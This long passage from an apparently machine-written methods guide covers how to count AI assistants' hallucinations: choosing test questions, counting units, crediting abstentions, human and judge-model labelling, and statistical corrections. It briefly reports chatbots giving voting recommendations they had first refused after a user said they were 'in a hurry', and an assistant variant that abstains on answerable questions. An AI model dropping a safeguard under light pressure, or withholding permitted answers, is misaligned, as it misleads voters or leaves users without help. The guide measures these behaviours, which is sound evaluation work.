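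## Choosing the questions and the unit of counting

Published error rates for AI assistants range from about 1% to more than 80%. Freiberger and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.4% of PRISMe's answers, while a technology news site reported in September 2026 that chatbots get shopping questions wrong 86% of the time. The rates vary partly because the models differ, but also because the researchers asked different questions, defined errors differently and divided by different totals.

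### Three consumer tests from 2026

Saturn, a British company that supplies AI software to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions about money. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) states that the models made mistakes 57% of the time on average. According to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), Saturn asked each question five times, which produced more than 10,000 responses, and left one retired model out of the average. A response passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

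Under that standard, a response can fail without containing a false statement. Responses that left out a required figure, limit or deadline made up 18.4% of the failures, and responses incomplete in some other way made up 37.1%. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% and outdated regulations for 2.3%. If each failure belongs to one category, about 32% of all responses failed because they were incomplete and about 3.5% because they contained an invented rule. Randall does not break down the remaining failures, some of which may also be false statements, so the hallucination rate is at least about 3.5% and may be higher.

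The failure rate also depended on how hard the questions were. The models failed on 46% of attempts at the easiest questions, which covered general financial literacy, and on 88% of attempts at questions that combined several tax rules with precise figures. Saturn could have reported a much higher or lower headline figure for the same models by changing the mix of easy and hard questions.

The 86% figure for shopping comes from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions, five times each, and collected 8,794 responses. For 86% of the questions, the responses contained a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction on an easily checked detail. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, turned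 this into the claim that the models were "wrong 86% of the time".

When responses conflict, at least one is wrong, but the other 39 or so may be right. Suppose each of the eight versions gives a wrong price for 15% of products, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one version is wrong about a given product is then 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. Product.ai's rule also covered facts other than prices and required the conflict to recur, but counting by question raises the figure in the same way. When the company checked 913 price answers against the current listings, 85% were correct. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300.

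A count of conflicts can also miss errors. If all eight versions repeat the same outdated price, they do not contradict each other.

Before the US midterm elections, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), using voters' questions. McQue (2026) covered the study for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

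About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had run part of the test through its API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website responses internally and found them similar.

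A test through the API measures the model with whatever instructions and tools the tester supplies, while the public uses a product to which the company has added its own. Evaluators who need the API for speed can also put a sample of the questions to the public website and publish both sets of results, with the number of questions in each.

The subject of the questions also affected the result. IFPG's October rate over all voter questions was only 5.1%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of the news coverage. The rate can also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in an earlier election test by Forum AI, 90% of four chatbots' answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice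 of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error.

None of these headline figures is a hallucination rate. Saturn's includes omissions, Product.ai's counts questions on which answers conflict, and Forum AI's 90% includes bias and poor sources. IFPG's figure is the closest to the factual rule, since an outdated deadline is false if a chatbot presents it as current. But the figure does not separate invented deadlines from those copied from an old page.

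### Where the questions come from

Questions from real users give the best estimate of what users will experience, because each question appears about as often as users ask it. An operator can draw them at random from the assistant's logs, after removing personal information. But a random sample may contain very few questions on an important subject. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September 2026. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one such request. Similarly, only three of the 305 questions in the PRISMe study's chats were about how long companies keep data.

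Logged questions also come without correct answers, so someone has to research each one. Some, such as "Did I already consent?", have no answer that an outsider could find.

Researchers without access to logs can ask people to write questions. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own prompts asking GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini for advice on spending and investing. The advice improved when the researchers used more structured prompts. A test that uses only carefully worded prompts may therefore overstate how well an assistant performs in ordinary use.

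Experts usually write questions whose answers they can establish in advance. The consumer group Which? put 40 questions on subjects such as personal finance, health and travel to each of six tools, and its experts assessed the answers. Such a set is easy to reuse with new models. However, the experts decide how much each subject counts, and a set of 40 questions has only a few on each subject.

Even a routine question may need many versions, because the correct answer can depend on where the user lives. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions about topics such as registration and voting by mail. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), which tested six models, notes that the rules on these topics differ between states and often between counties. The error rate for "How do I register?" therefore depends on which places the testers choose.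 Answers to questions about privacy rights also vary by region.

A deliberately hard set of questions finds weaknesses quickly and separates strong models that would all do well on ordinary ones. NPR ran a small test of this kind alongside its report on the IFPG study. Its reporters posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", four gave lists of candidates to at least some of the voters.

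OpenAI objected that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". That objection would be valid against an estimate of how often voters receive such lists, but it doesn't undermine the finding that an ordinary remark could get round a refusal.

Evaluators can combine the approaches if they keep the results for each group of questions separate. Suppose that 10% of the questions in an assistant's logs concern account deletion. To get enough data on that subject, the evaluators test 100 deletion questions and 100 others, and find hallucinations in 12 of the deletion answers and 2 of the others. The pooled rate of 7% overstates the rate in real use, because deletion questions make up half of the test but only a tenth of the logs. Weighting each group by its share of the logs gives 0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 2%, or 3%. The evaluators should also publish the 12%, because it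 is the rate for users who ask about deleting an account.

### Question sets about privacy policies

In *GenAIPABench*, Hamid, Samidi and colleagues (2023) built what they believed was the first benchmark for AI privacy assistants. It has 32 questions about privacy policies and six about data protection law. The policy questions fall into eight categories, such as transparency and user control, with four questions in each. For each category, the team adapted three questions from website FAQs and online forums and took the fourth from an earlier study that collected questions from ordinary users. Each question has paraphrases to test whether an assistant answers consistently.

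Two experts wrote answers for five companies' policies and checked each other's work. This took so much effort that the team limited each category to four questions. The software can ask the questions with the policy, without it, or after asking the model for a summary, so the benchmark can measure how much the source text helps. It was first used to test ChatGPT-4, Bard and Bing AI, which are now of historical interest only.

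Frasheri, Bakhtiarnia and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based methods good enough for detecting unfair terms of service?*, covered more policies with fewer questions. Their dataset, ToS-Busters, applies 12 multiple-choice questions to 220 policies, with reference answers from PrivacySpy, a non-profit project that grades policies. GPT-4 Turbo did best, answering 53.3% correctly, compared with 24% for random choice. Its accuracy was lowest (20.9%) on the question of when a policy allows law enforcement access, and highest (71.4%) on whether the company will notify users of meaningful changes.

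The remaining 46.7% is not a hallucination rate either. The prompt allowed only an option number as a reply, so the models could not explain their answers or express doubt. A wrong choice between two similar options counted the same as a complete misreading. The models are also old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Both benchmarks assume that each question has a correct answer. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025) reject that assumption in *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, writing that perhaps the most common answer to a question of legal interpretation is "it depends". Their dataset covers 149 firms, from the most visited websites to obscure ones, and includes documents that the privacy policies incorporate by reference, such as terms of use and cookie notices.

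Two law students independently answered 64 multiple-choice questions about each firm, highlighting the relevant text and recording their confidence. The median policy took 89 minutes to code. Each week for the first ten weeks, the researchers reviewed the students' disagreements and traced each to one of five causes: a confusing question, unsuitable answer options, a legal rule that the options did not reflect, a student's mistake, or ambiguity in the policy itself. They corrected the first four causes but kept disagreements that came from the policy.

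This matters for counting hallucinations because a model can disagree with one competent reader and agree with another. If the two students disagree about whether a policy allows the sale of data, an unqualified "no" from an assistant is not clearly false, but it hides the doubt. Evaluators could score such questions separately and check whether the answer conveys the ambiguity. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein found that the models they tested varied widely and did poorly on many tasks.

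Their answer options also distinguish a policy that does not mention a subject from one to which the question does not apply. For example, a question about how personal data is stored does not apply to a company that collects none. Users may also have legal rights that the policy does not mention. The answer "The policy does not say whether you can have your data deleted" may be faithful to the text, yet leave a European user unaware of a right under the GDPR.

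### What to divide by

After choosing the questions, evaluators have to choose the unit in which to count hallucinations. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented shop, tests its assistant in 50 conversations of four questions each. The assistant answers 160 of the 200 questions and abstains on the other 40, so its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. The answers contain 480 claims, of which 20 are hallucinations. Those 20 claims occur in 16 answers, which are spread across 10 conversations.

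| Unit | Hallucinated units | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim | 20 of 480 | 4.2% |
| Question asked | 16 of 200 | 8.0% |
| Question answered | 16 of 160 | 10.0% |
| Conversation | 10 of 50 | 20.0% |

All four rates come from the same test. A rate "per answer" could mean either of the middle two, depending on whether the evaluators count an abstention as an answer. PRISMe's 368 answers included replies that the policy contained no clear details, so its 1.4% is a rate per question asked.

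The rate per claim helps developers who want to find and correct individual errors, but an assistant can lower it by adding claims that are easy to get right. If Larkmoor's assistant added two safe and obvious claims to every answer, the total would rise to 800 claims and the rate would fall to 2.5%, even though the number of hallucinations would still be 20.

The hallucination rate per question answered shows how far a user can rely on the answers the assistant gives. The rate per question asked shows how often a question leads to a hallucination, which helps estimate the total number of errors in a month of use.

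Counting by conversation matters because people often ask several questions before they act. In the PRISMe study, only 1.4% of the answers contained a hallucination. But the five hallucinations went to at least two of the 22 participants, so between 9% and 23% of participants received one. The gap was wider in NPR's test, where no chatbot recommended a candidate in its first reply, but chatbots did so later in the conversation in eight of the 15 pairings of chatbot and voter.

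Evaluators face a similar choice when they ask each question several times. If an assistant answers a question wrongly on one of five attempts, they can count one bad response out of five or one bad question out of one. Saturn averaged over responses, while Product.ai counted questions for its headline figure. Both methods are legitimate, but the resulting rates are not comparable.

Technical failures should also be counted in the total. Some models in the ToS-Busters test could not process every policy, and Frasheri and colleagues left out the failed cases. Mixtral, the best of the open-source models, failed on 13 of the 220 policies. The researchers then recalculated the results using only the policies that all the models had processed, and the scores hardly changed. Without that check, failing on the longest and hardest documents could have given a model an advantage.

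### Questions that the policy does not answer

The share of unanswerable questions can affect a hallucination rate more than any of these choices. Freiberger and colleagues trace PRISMe's hallucinations to such questions, which made up 45 of the 339 (13%) in their replay. If all five hallucinations came from those 45, the rate was 11% among them and zero among the rest.

That condition may not hold exactly. The researchers left 29 of the original 368 questions out of the replay, and one or more of the hallucinations could have come from those. Five cases are also too few to fix the rate at all precisely. But the calculation shows how the mix of questions can produce almost any total:

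overall rate = (share unanswerable × rate on unanswerable questions) + (share answerable × rate on answerable questions)

If an assistant hallucinates on 11% of unanswerable questions and never on answerable ones, its overall hallucination rate will depend on the mix of questions in the test. The rate would be about 0.6% if 5% of the questions were unanswerable, 3.3% if 30% were, and 6.7% if 60% were.

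The wording of a question can change which group it belongs to. If a policy gives no retention period, "How long does the company keep my data?" has no answer, but "Does the policy state how long the company keeps my data?" can still be answered with no. Several of the questions in GenAIPABench and ToS-Busters ask whether the policy states something, while users more often ask for the detail itself. A benchmark of questions like the former gives a model fewer opportunities to invent missing details.

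Evaluators should therefore mark each question as answerable or unanswerable before they see any responses, and publish a rate for each group. Recording why a question is unanswerable also helps. The policy may omit a fact about the company, the answer may depend on the user's history, or the user may be asking the assistant about itself, as in the question about the worst policy it had read. Better documents could fix only the first problem, a fact missing from the policy.

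### Credit for abstaining

An assistant can avoid hallucinating on unanswerable questions by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that many tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly guessing how long Larkmoor keeps its order records. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Under this scoring, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

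Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then lose 1.8 points on average by guessing (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3), so it should abstain. It gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

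Chatbots do not seem to abstain much on everyday questions. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that a chatbot asked for a price will almost always give a number.

Abstaining too often is also a fault, and a hallucination rate alone does not reveal it. Suppose 50 of Larkmoor's 200 test questions are unanswerable, and the shop compares its assistant with a more cautious version.

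| | Original version | Cautious version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 30 | 45 |
| Abstentions on answerable questions | 10 | 55 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 16 | 8 |
| Other answers, all correct | 144 | 92 |
| Coverage | 80% | 50% |
| Hallucinations per question asked | 8% | 4% |
| Hallucinations per question answered | 10% | 8% |

The cautious version halves the rate per question asked, but mostly by answering fewer questions, since the rate per question answered falls only from 10% to 8%. The drop in overall coverage overstates the loss to users, because abstaining is the right response to most unanswerable questions. On the 150 answerable questions, coverage falls from 93% to 63%, so 45 more users ask something the policy covers and get no answer.

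Which version is better depends on how the shop values each outcome. If the test awards points only for correct answers, the original version scores 144 and the cautious version 92. Adding a point for each abstention on an unanswerable question narrows the gap, to 174 against 137. The cautious version scores higher only if the test deducts more than about 4.6 points for each hallucination. That penalty could be reasonable for questions about refund deadlines, where a wrong answer can cost a customer the whole refund, but hardly for questions about the shop's opening hours.

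## Labelling the answers: human readers and judge models

Once the assistant has answered the test questions, either people or a second language model, called a judge model, must decide which answers contain hallucinations. Both make mistakes, and when hallucinations are rare, even a few wrong labels can greatly change the measured rate.

### A procedure for human readers

1. **Save the source text.** Keep a dated copy of the policy, along with the exact text the assistant received.
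2. **Practise on spare answers.** Readers apply the chosen definition to about 50 answers from outside the test, and the evaluators reword any instruction that causes confusion. After that the rule stays fixed.
3. **Hide where each answer came from.** Remove the names of systems and versions and shuffle the answers. If a judge model has already labelled them, hide its labels too. The experts who checked the judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) worked from sheets that showed neither the model's identity nor the judge's label.
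4. **Use two readers.** Each labels every answer alone and notes the passage that supports the decision.
5. **Measure agreement before any discussion.** Afterwards, the readers will have influenced each other.
6. **Settle disputes by a rule chosen in advance.** For example, a third reader sees both sets of reasons and decides. If the policy itself supports both readings, label the answer ambiguous and report such cases separately.

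The second reader matters because careful people miss errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Two people independently read 80 of its conversations without seeing any automatic scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one reader had missed a real defect.

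These readers agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, or 90%. But both passed most conversations, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) = 0.61

The rarer hallucinations are, the more the raw percentage of agreement overstates how consistently readers identify them. Suppose two readers label 368 answers and each marks five as hallucinations, but only three of those are the same. They agree on 98.9% of the answers, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.59. Evaluators should publish kappa together with the number of answers both readers marked and the number only one marked.

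Low agreement can also mean that the labelling rule is unclear. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give in to challenges, kappa between two people was 0.395 on a shared set of 30 items. Kappa between people and the judge model was slightly higher, at 0.405 to 0.469. Most disagreements were about partial capitulation, so a better judge would not have settled them.

### When developers label their own system

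Freiberger and colleagues judged the answers of their own tool, PRISMe, in both the original study and the replay with retrieval. Their full paper doesn't describe a second reader or blinding for either.

Developers know what a vague answer was supposed to mean, so they may read it more generously than a user would. They may also know the policy so well that they miss what an answer leaves out. If they can see which version produced an answer, their hopes for the new version can affect close decisions. In the replay, Freiberger and colleagues judged whether each refusal to answer was justified, and accepted 42 because the policy was vague or only implicit. An outsider might have found an adequate answer in some of those policies. With five hallucinations before the change and none after it, one or two generous labels would matter.

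Developers have useful knowledge of their system. The PRISMe team, for instance, could tell that some poor answers came from incompletely copied policies. Developers can share this knowledge by explaining the system and helping to write the guide, while outsiders assign the labels.

If the budget allows only one outside annotator, that person's labels can serve as a check on the authors' own. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), four authors and one outside annotator rated a sample of 198 answers. Pairs that included the outsider agreed at least as well as pairs of authors. That is reassuring, but an outsider who works from the authors' guide can adopt their blind spots.

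### How judge models err

A judge model receives the question, the source text, the answer and the labelling rule in its prompt, and returns a label. It can process thousands of answers at little cost. Two numbers describe its mistakes: sensitivity, the share of hallucinations it catches, and specificity, the share of sound answers it passes.

Both numbers can change with the prompt and the subject, even when the model stays the same. GPT-5.4 flagged 48% or 86% of the same answers depending on the rule in its prompt, as the section on definitions showed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

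*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how far judges can differ on the same answers. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat took 916 answers that a detection model had flagged in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked unsupported passages. They kept one copy of each answer unchanged and repaired three others, deleting the unsupported claims in one, replacing them with source text in another and having a model rewrite them in the third. Three judges labelled every version using the same prompt. The table gives the share each judge labelled as hallucinated, with some figures calculated from the published differences.

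| Version | Qwen-2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Rewritten | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |
| Replaced with source text | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Deleted | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |

All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, but rewriting cut the rate by 28 percentage points according to Qwen and by only 1.5 according to Gemma.

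Low specificity explains much of the gap. People had found nothing wrong with 176 of the unchanged answers, yet Qwen passed only 25.6% of these, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. The detection model had already wrongly flagged all 176, so they were probably harder to judge than ordinary sound answers. Even so, none of the three columns can be used to estimate the true rate.

Agreement among judge models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. By one measure based on how their errors coincided, the whole panel was worth about two independent votes. In smaller panels, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less similar ones slightly improved the majority decision.

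### A judge that reported no failures

The ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied had a built-in judge and an automatic pass-or-fail check. In one batch, the check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human review found. In a batch of 100 conversations, it reported a failure rate of 0%, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The judge model recorded many such problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its instructions let it score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service. It wrote 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and 113 of those conversations lost marks for brand voice. The scores did not affect the pass-or-fail result, because a conversation failed only if the software crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

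A test of the judge's individual decisions could have missed this fault. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most small decisions can be correct while the way a pipeline combines them is wrong. For that reason, people in that study checked the final labels used to calculate its rates. An operator can also plant answers with known errors, such as false refund periods, and check whether the final count includes them.

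The check was worst at problems that spanned several turns. If a refund assistant told a customer that the refund window was 14 days in its first answer and 30 days in its fourth, a judge that saw only the last answer could not detect the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues studied a single system and deliberately used many conversations of this kind, so the share of problems the check missed may not apply elsewhere.

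### Correcting the judge's count

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true rate from the rate it reports. The flagged answers consist of real hallucinations that the judge caught and sound answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

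observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 2% of answers and has sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.99. The estimated hallucination rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. If the specificity is 0.98 instead, the numerator is zero and so is the estimate. The table shows what each case implies for 10,000 answers.

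| | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 0.98 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Real hallucinations among them | 101 | 0 |
| False alarms among them | 99 | 200 |
| Hallucinations the judge missed | 25 | 0 |
| Estimated true rate | 1.3% | 0% |

The same 2% could therefore mean that the assistant hallucinates in about one answer in 80, or not at all. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would need to know the specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point. If people check 200 sound answers, they should expect two false alarms in the first case and four in the second, and chance could easily produce that difference.

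With a specificity of 0.97, the formula gives −1.3%, which is impossible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, replace negative values with zero. But a negative result may also mean that the measured specificity is too low for these answers, or that chance has distorted one of the figures.

If a judge flags no hallucinations, the correction cannot account for any it missed, because the formula gives zero or less when the observed rate is zero. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, an observed rate of 10% from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.20 implies a true rate of 50% if the judge's specificity is perfect, but 33% if it is 0.95.

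### Why low rates are the hardest case

When hallucinations are rare, a judge can flag more sound answers than hallucinations, because nearly all the answers it checks are sound. In 1,000 answers with a true hallucination rate of 20%, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags about 160 hallucinations and 8 sound answers. At a true rate of 1%, it flags about 8 hallucinations and 10 sound answers. False alarms outnumber correct flags whenever the true rate is below about 1.2%.

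PRISMe's rate was close to that point. If the researchers' labels are correct, this judge would be expected to catch four of the five hallucinations and wrongly flag about four of the 363 other answers. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would wrongly flag about 18 of them.

Rare hallucinations also make the correction imprecise. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate. When the true rate is low and the judge has labelled a very large number of answers, most of the uncertainty comes from the measured specificity:

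standard error ≈ (1 − true rate) × √[specificity × (1 − specificity) / sound answers checked] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. For an estimate of 1.3%, it is about 1.2 percentage points if people have checked 100 sound answers and about 0.4 if they have checked 1,000.

At that point the evaluators could consider doing without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared using human labels to measure the judge's error rates for this correction with using the same number of labels to estimate the true rate directly from a random sample. Their condition for the judge to help implies that, at a true rate of 1.4%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to exceed about 0.987. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough for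 the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human labels differently. The judge labels every answer, people label a random sample, and the evaluators measure how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate in that sample. They then apply the difference to the judge's overall rate:

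estimated rate = judge's overall rate + (human rate in the sample − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of all answers. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 2.4% and human readers find hallucinations in 1.5%. The estimated hallucination rate for all answers is 2.0% + (1.5% − 2.4%), or 1.1%. This is lower than the human figure because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

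A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. For the judge in the earlier example it would be about 0.5, which gives 1.3%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ is more precise still. On data from Chatbot Arena, with people's votes known for a tenth of the comparisons, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide. They simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, so they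 did not test either method's intervals at 1% or 2%.

PPI is unreliable when the human-labelled answers are not representative. Evaluators may add known hallucinations to the labelled set because a random sample contains too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. The hallucination rate in that set is then too high, and the judge's average error generally is too. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that this biased PPI but not the Rogan–Gladen correction, which only requires the judge's error rate for each type of answer, hallucinated or sound, to be the same in the labelled and unlabelled sets.

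A judge's error rates can differ between the models it assesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges assessed Qwen's answers much more reliably. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma behind by 33 points with one judge, and the confidence interval excluded zero. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the gap at 14.9 points.

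The same problem could affect a comparison of an assistant with and without retrieval, because a judge model may find answers that quote a policy easier or harder to check than answers that do not. Evaluators should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each version.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) as a warning sign. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so the correction becomes unstable when J is close to zero. But a high J doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate when hallucinations are rare. The judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 has a J of 0.78, yet it could have flagged 2% of answers even if none contained hallucinations.

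When human labels are very scarce, a third option is to estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels suggest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, which accepts some bias in return for less random variation. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when answers were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

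### How many answers people should read

For a test of a few hundred answers, people should read them all. Reading 368 short answers twice is manageable, and it avoids having to estimate a judge model's specificity to the nearest half percentage point.

For a larger test, the judge model can help people choose which answers to label. Kim proposes a two-stage design in which a judge labels every answer and people label a sample drawn with known probabilities. Because the probabilities are known, the estimate remains valid even if the judge is poor.

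Suppose the judge labels 10,000 answers and flags 200. People read all 200 and confirm 101 hallucinations. They also read 800 random answers from the 9,800 that the judge passed, and find two more. Each of those two represents 9,800 / 800 = 12.25 answers, so the estimated total is 101 + 24.5, or about 1.3% of the 10,000. If people had read only the flagged answers, they would have reported 1.0% and couldn't have estimated how many hallucinations the judge missed.

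In this example, the standard error is about half what it would be if people had read 1,000 answers chosen entirely at random. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the answers the judge passed. Finding one missed hallucination among them instead of two would lower the estimate to 1.1%, and finding three would raise it to 1.4%. Extra reading time is therefore best spent on passed answers. Reading a few dozen is not enough, because they will usually contain no hallucinations even if the judge misses many. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with rare failures in general, with direct sampling finding no failures in most of its test cases.

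Kim also shows how to plan the number of human labels when people read a simple random sample. A test that needs *n* human labels without a judge needs at least *n* × (1 − R²) with one, however many answers the judge labels. R² is the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If R² is 0.7 and the judge labels 2,000 answers, a test that would otherwise need 200 human labels needs 65. But R² falls when hallucinations are rare. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, R² is only about 0.4 when the true hallucination rate is 1.3%, so a test that needs 1,000 human labels without the judge still needs at least 600 with it.

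A reasonable plan for a large test is for human readers to check every answer the judge flagged, or a random few hundred if there are too many, and at least 800 to 1,000 of the answers it passed. The passed sample should include enough answers on subjects where the judge is likely to be weak, such as questions the policy does not answer. If evaluators sample some subjects more heavily, they have to weight each subject separately. The readers should receive the flagged and passed answers in one shuffled set, so they don't know which ones the judge flagged.

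The weights are also needed to estimate the judge's sensitivity. In the example, people found 103 hallucinations, of which the judge had flagged 101. The two it missed represent 24.5 hallucinations after weighting, so the estimated sensitivity is 101 / 125.5, or 80%. Without the weights, it would be 101 / 103, or 98%.

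## What a low observed rate shows and what it does not

Even if every label in the PRISMe study is correct, five hallucinations in 368 answers (1.36%) give only a rough estimate of how often the assistant hallucinates. The true rate, meaning the long-run rate under the same conditions, could plausibly be less than half or more than twice the observed rate.

Published tests often give readers no way to judge what a low error rate shows. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

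### An interval for 5 in 368

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that are compatible with the observed count. If evaluators could repeat a test many times, a good 95% method would produce a range containing the true rate in 95% of the repetitions. The textbook formula is:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √[observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of answers]

For PRISMe, this gives 1.36% ± 1.18 percentage points, or about 0.2% to 2.5%.

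The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages from large samples roughly follow the normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve. Counts of rare events are lopsided, because a count of five can fall by at most five but rise much further. If PRISMe's true rate were exactly 1.36%, intervals calculated with this formula from samples of 368 independent answers would contain that rate only about 87% of the time.

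The formula works worst at the lowest counts. With one to three hallucinations in 368 answers, the lower limit is negative. With none, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the assistant's true rate could be above zero.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly drawing new samples from the original one, also performed badly. They don't help when the observed count is zero, because every sample drawn from one without hallucinations also has none.

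Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible true rate. For a true rate of 3%, the standard error is 0.89 percentage points, so an observed rate of 1.36% is only 1.8 standard errors away. The Wilson interval therefore includes 3%, although the normal interval does not.

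With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of answers and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²]) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For PRISMe, the interval is 1.86% ± 1.28 points, or about 0.6% to 3.1%. Its centre is higher than the observed rate, so it extends further above that rate than below it.

| Method | 5 in 368 | 0 in 368 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.2% to 2.5% | 0% to 0% |
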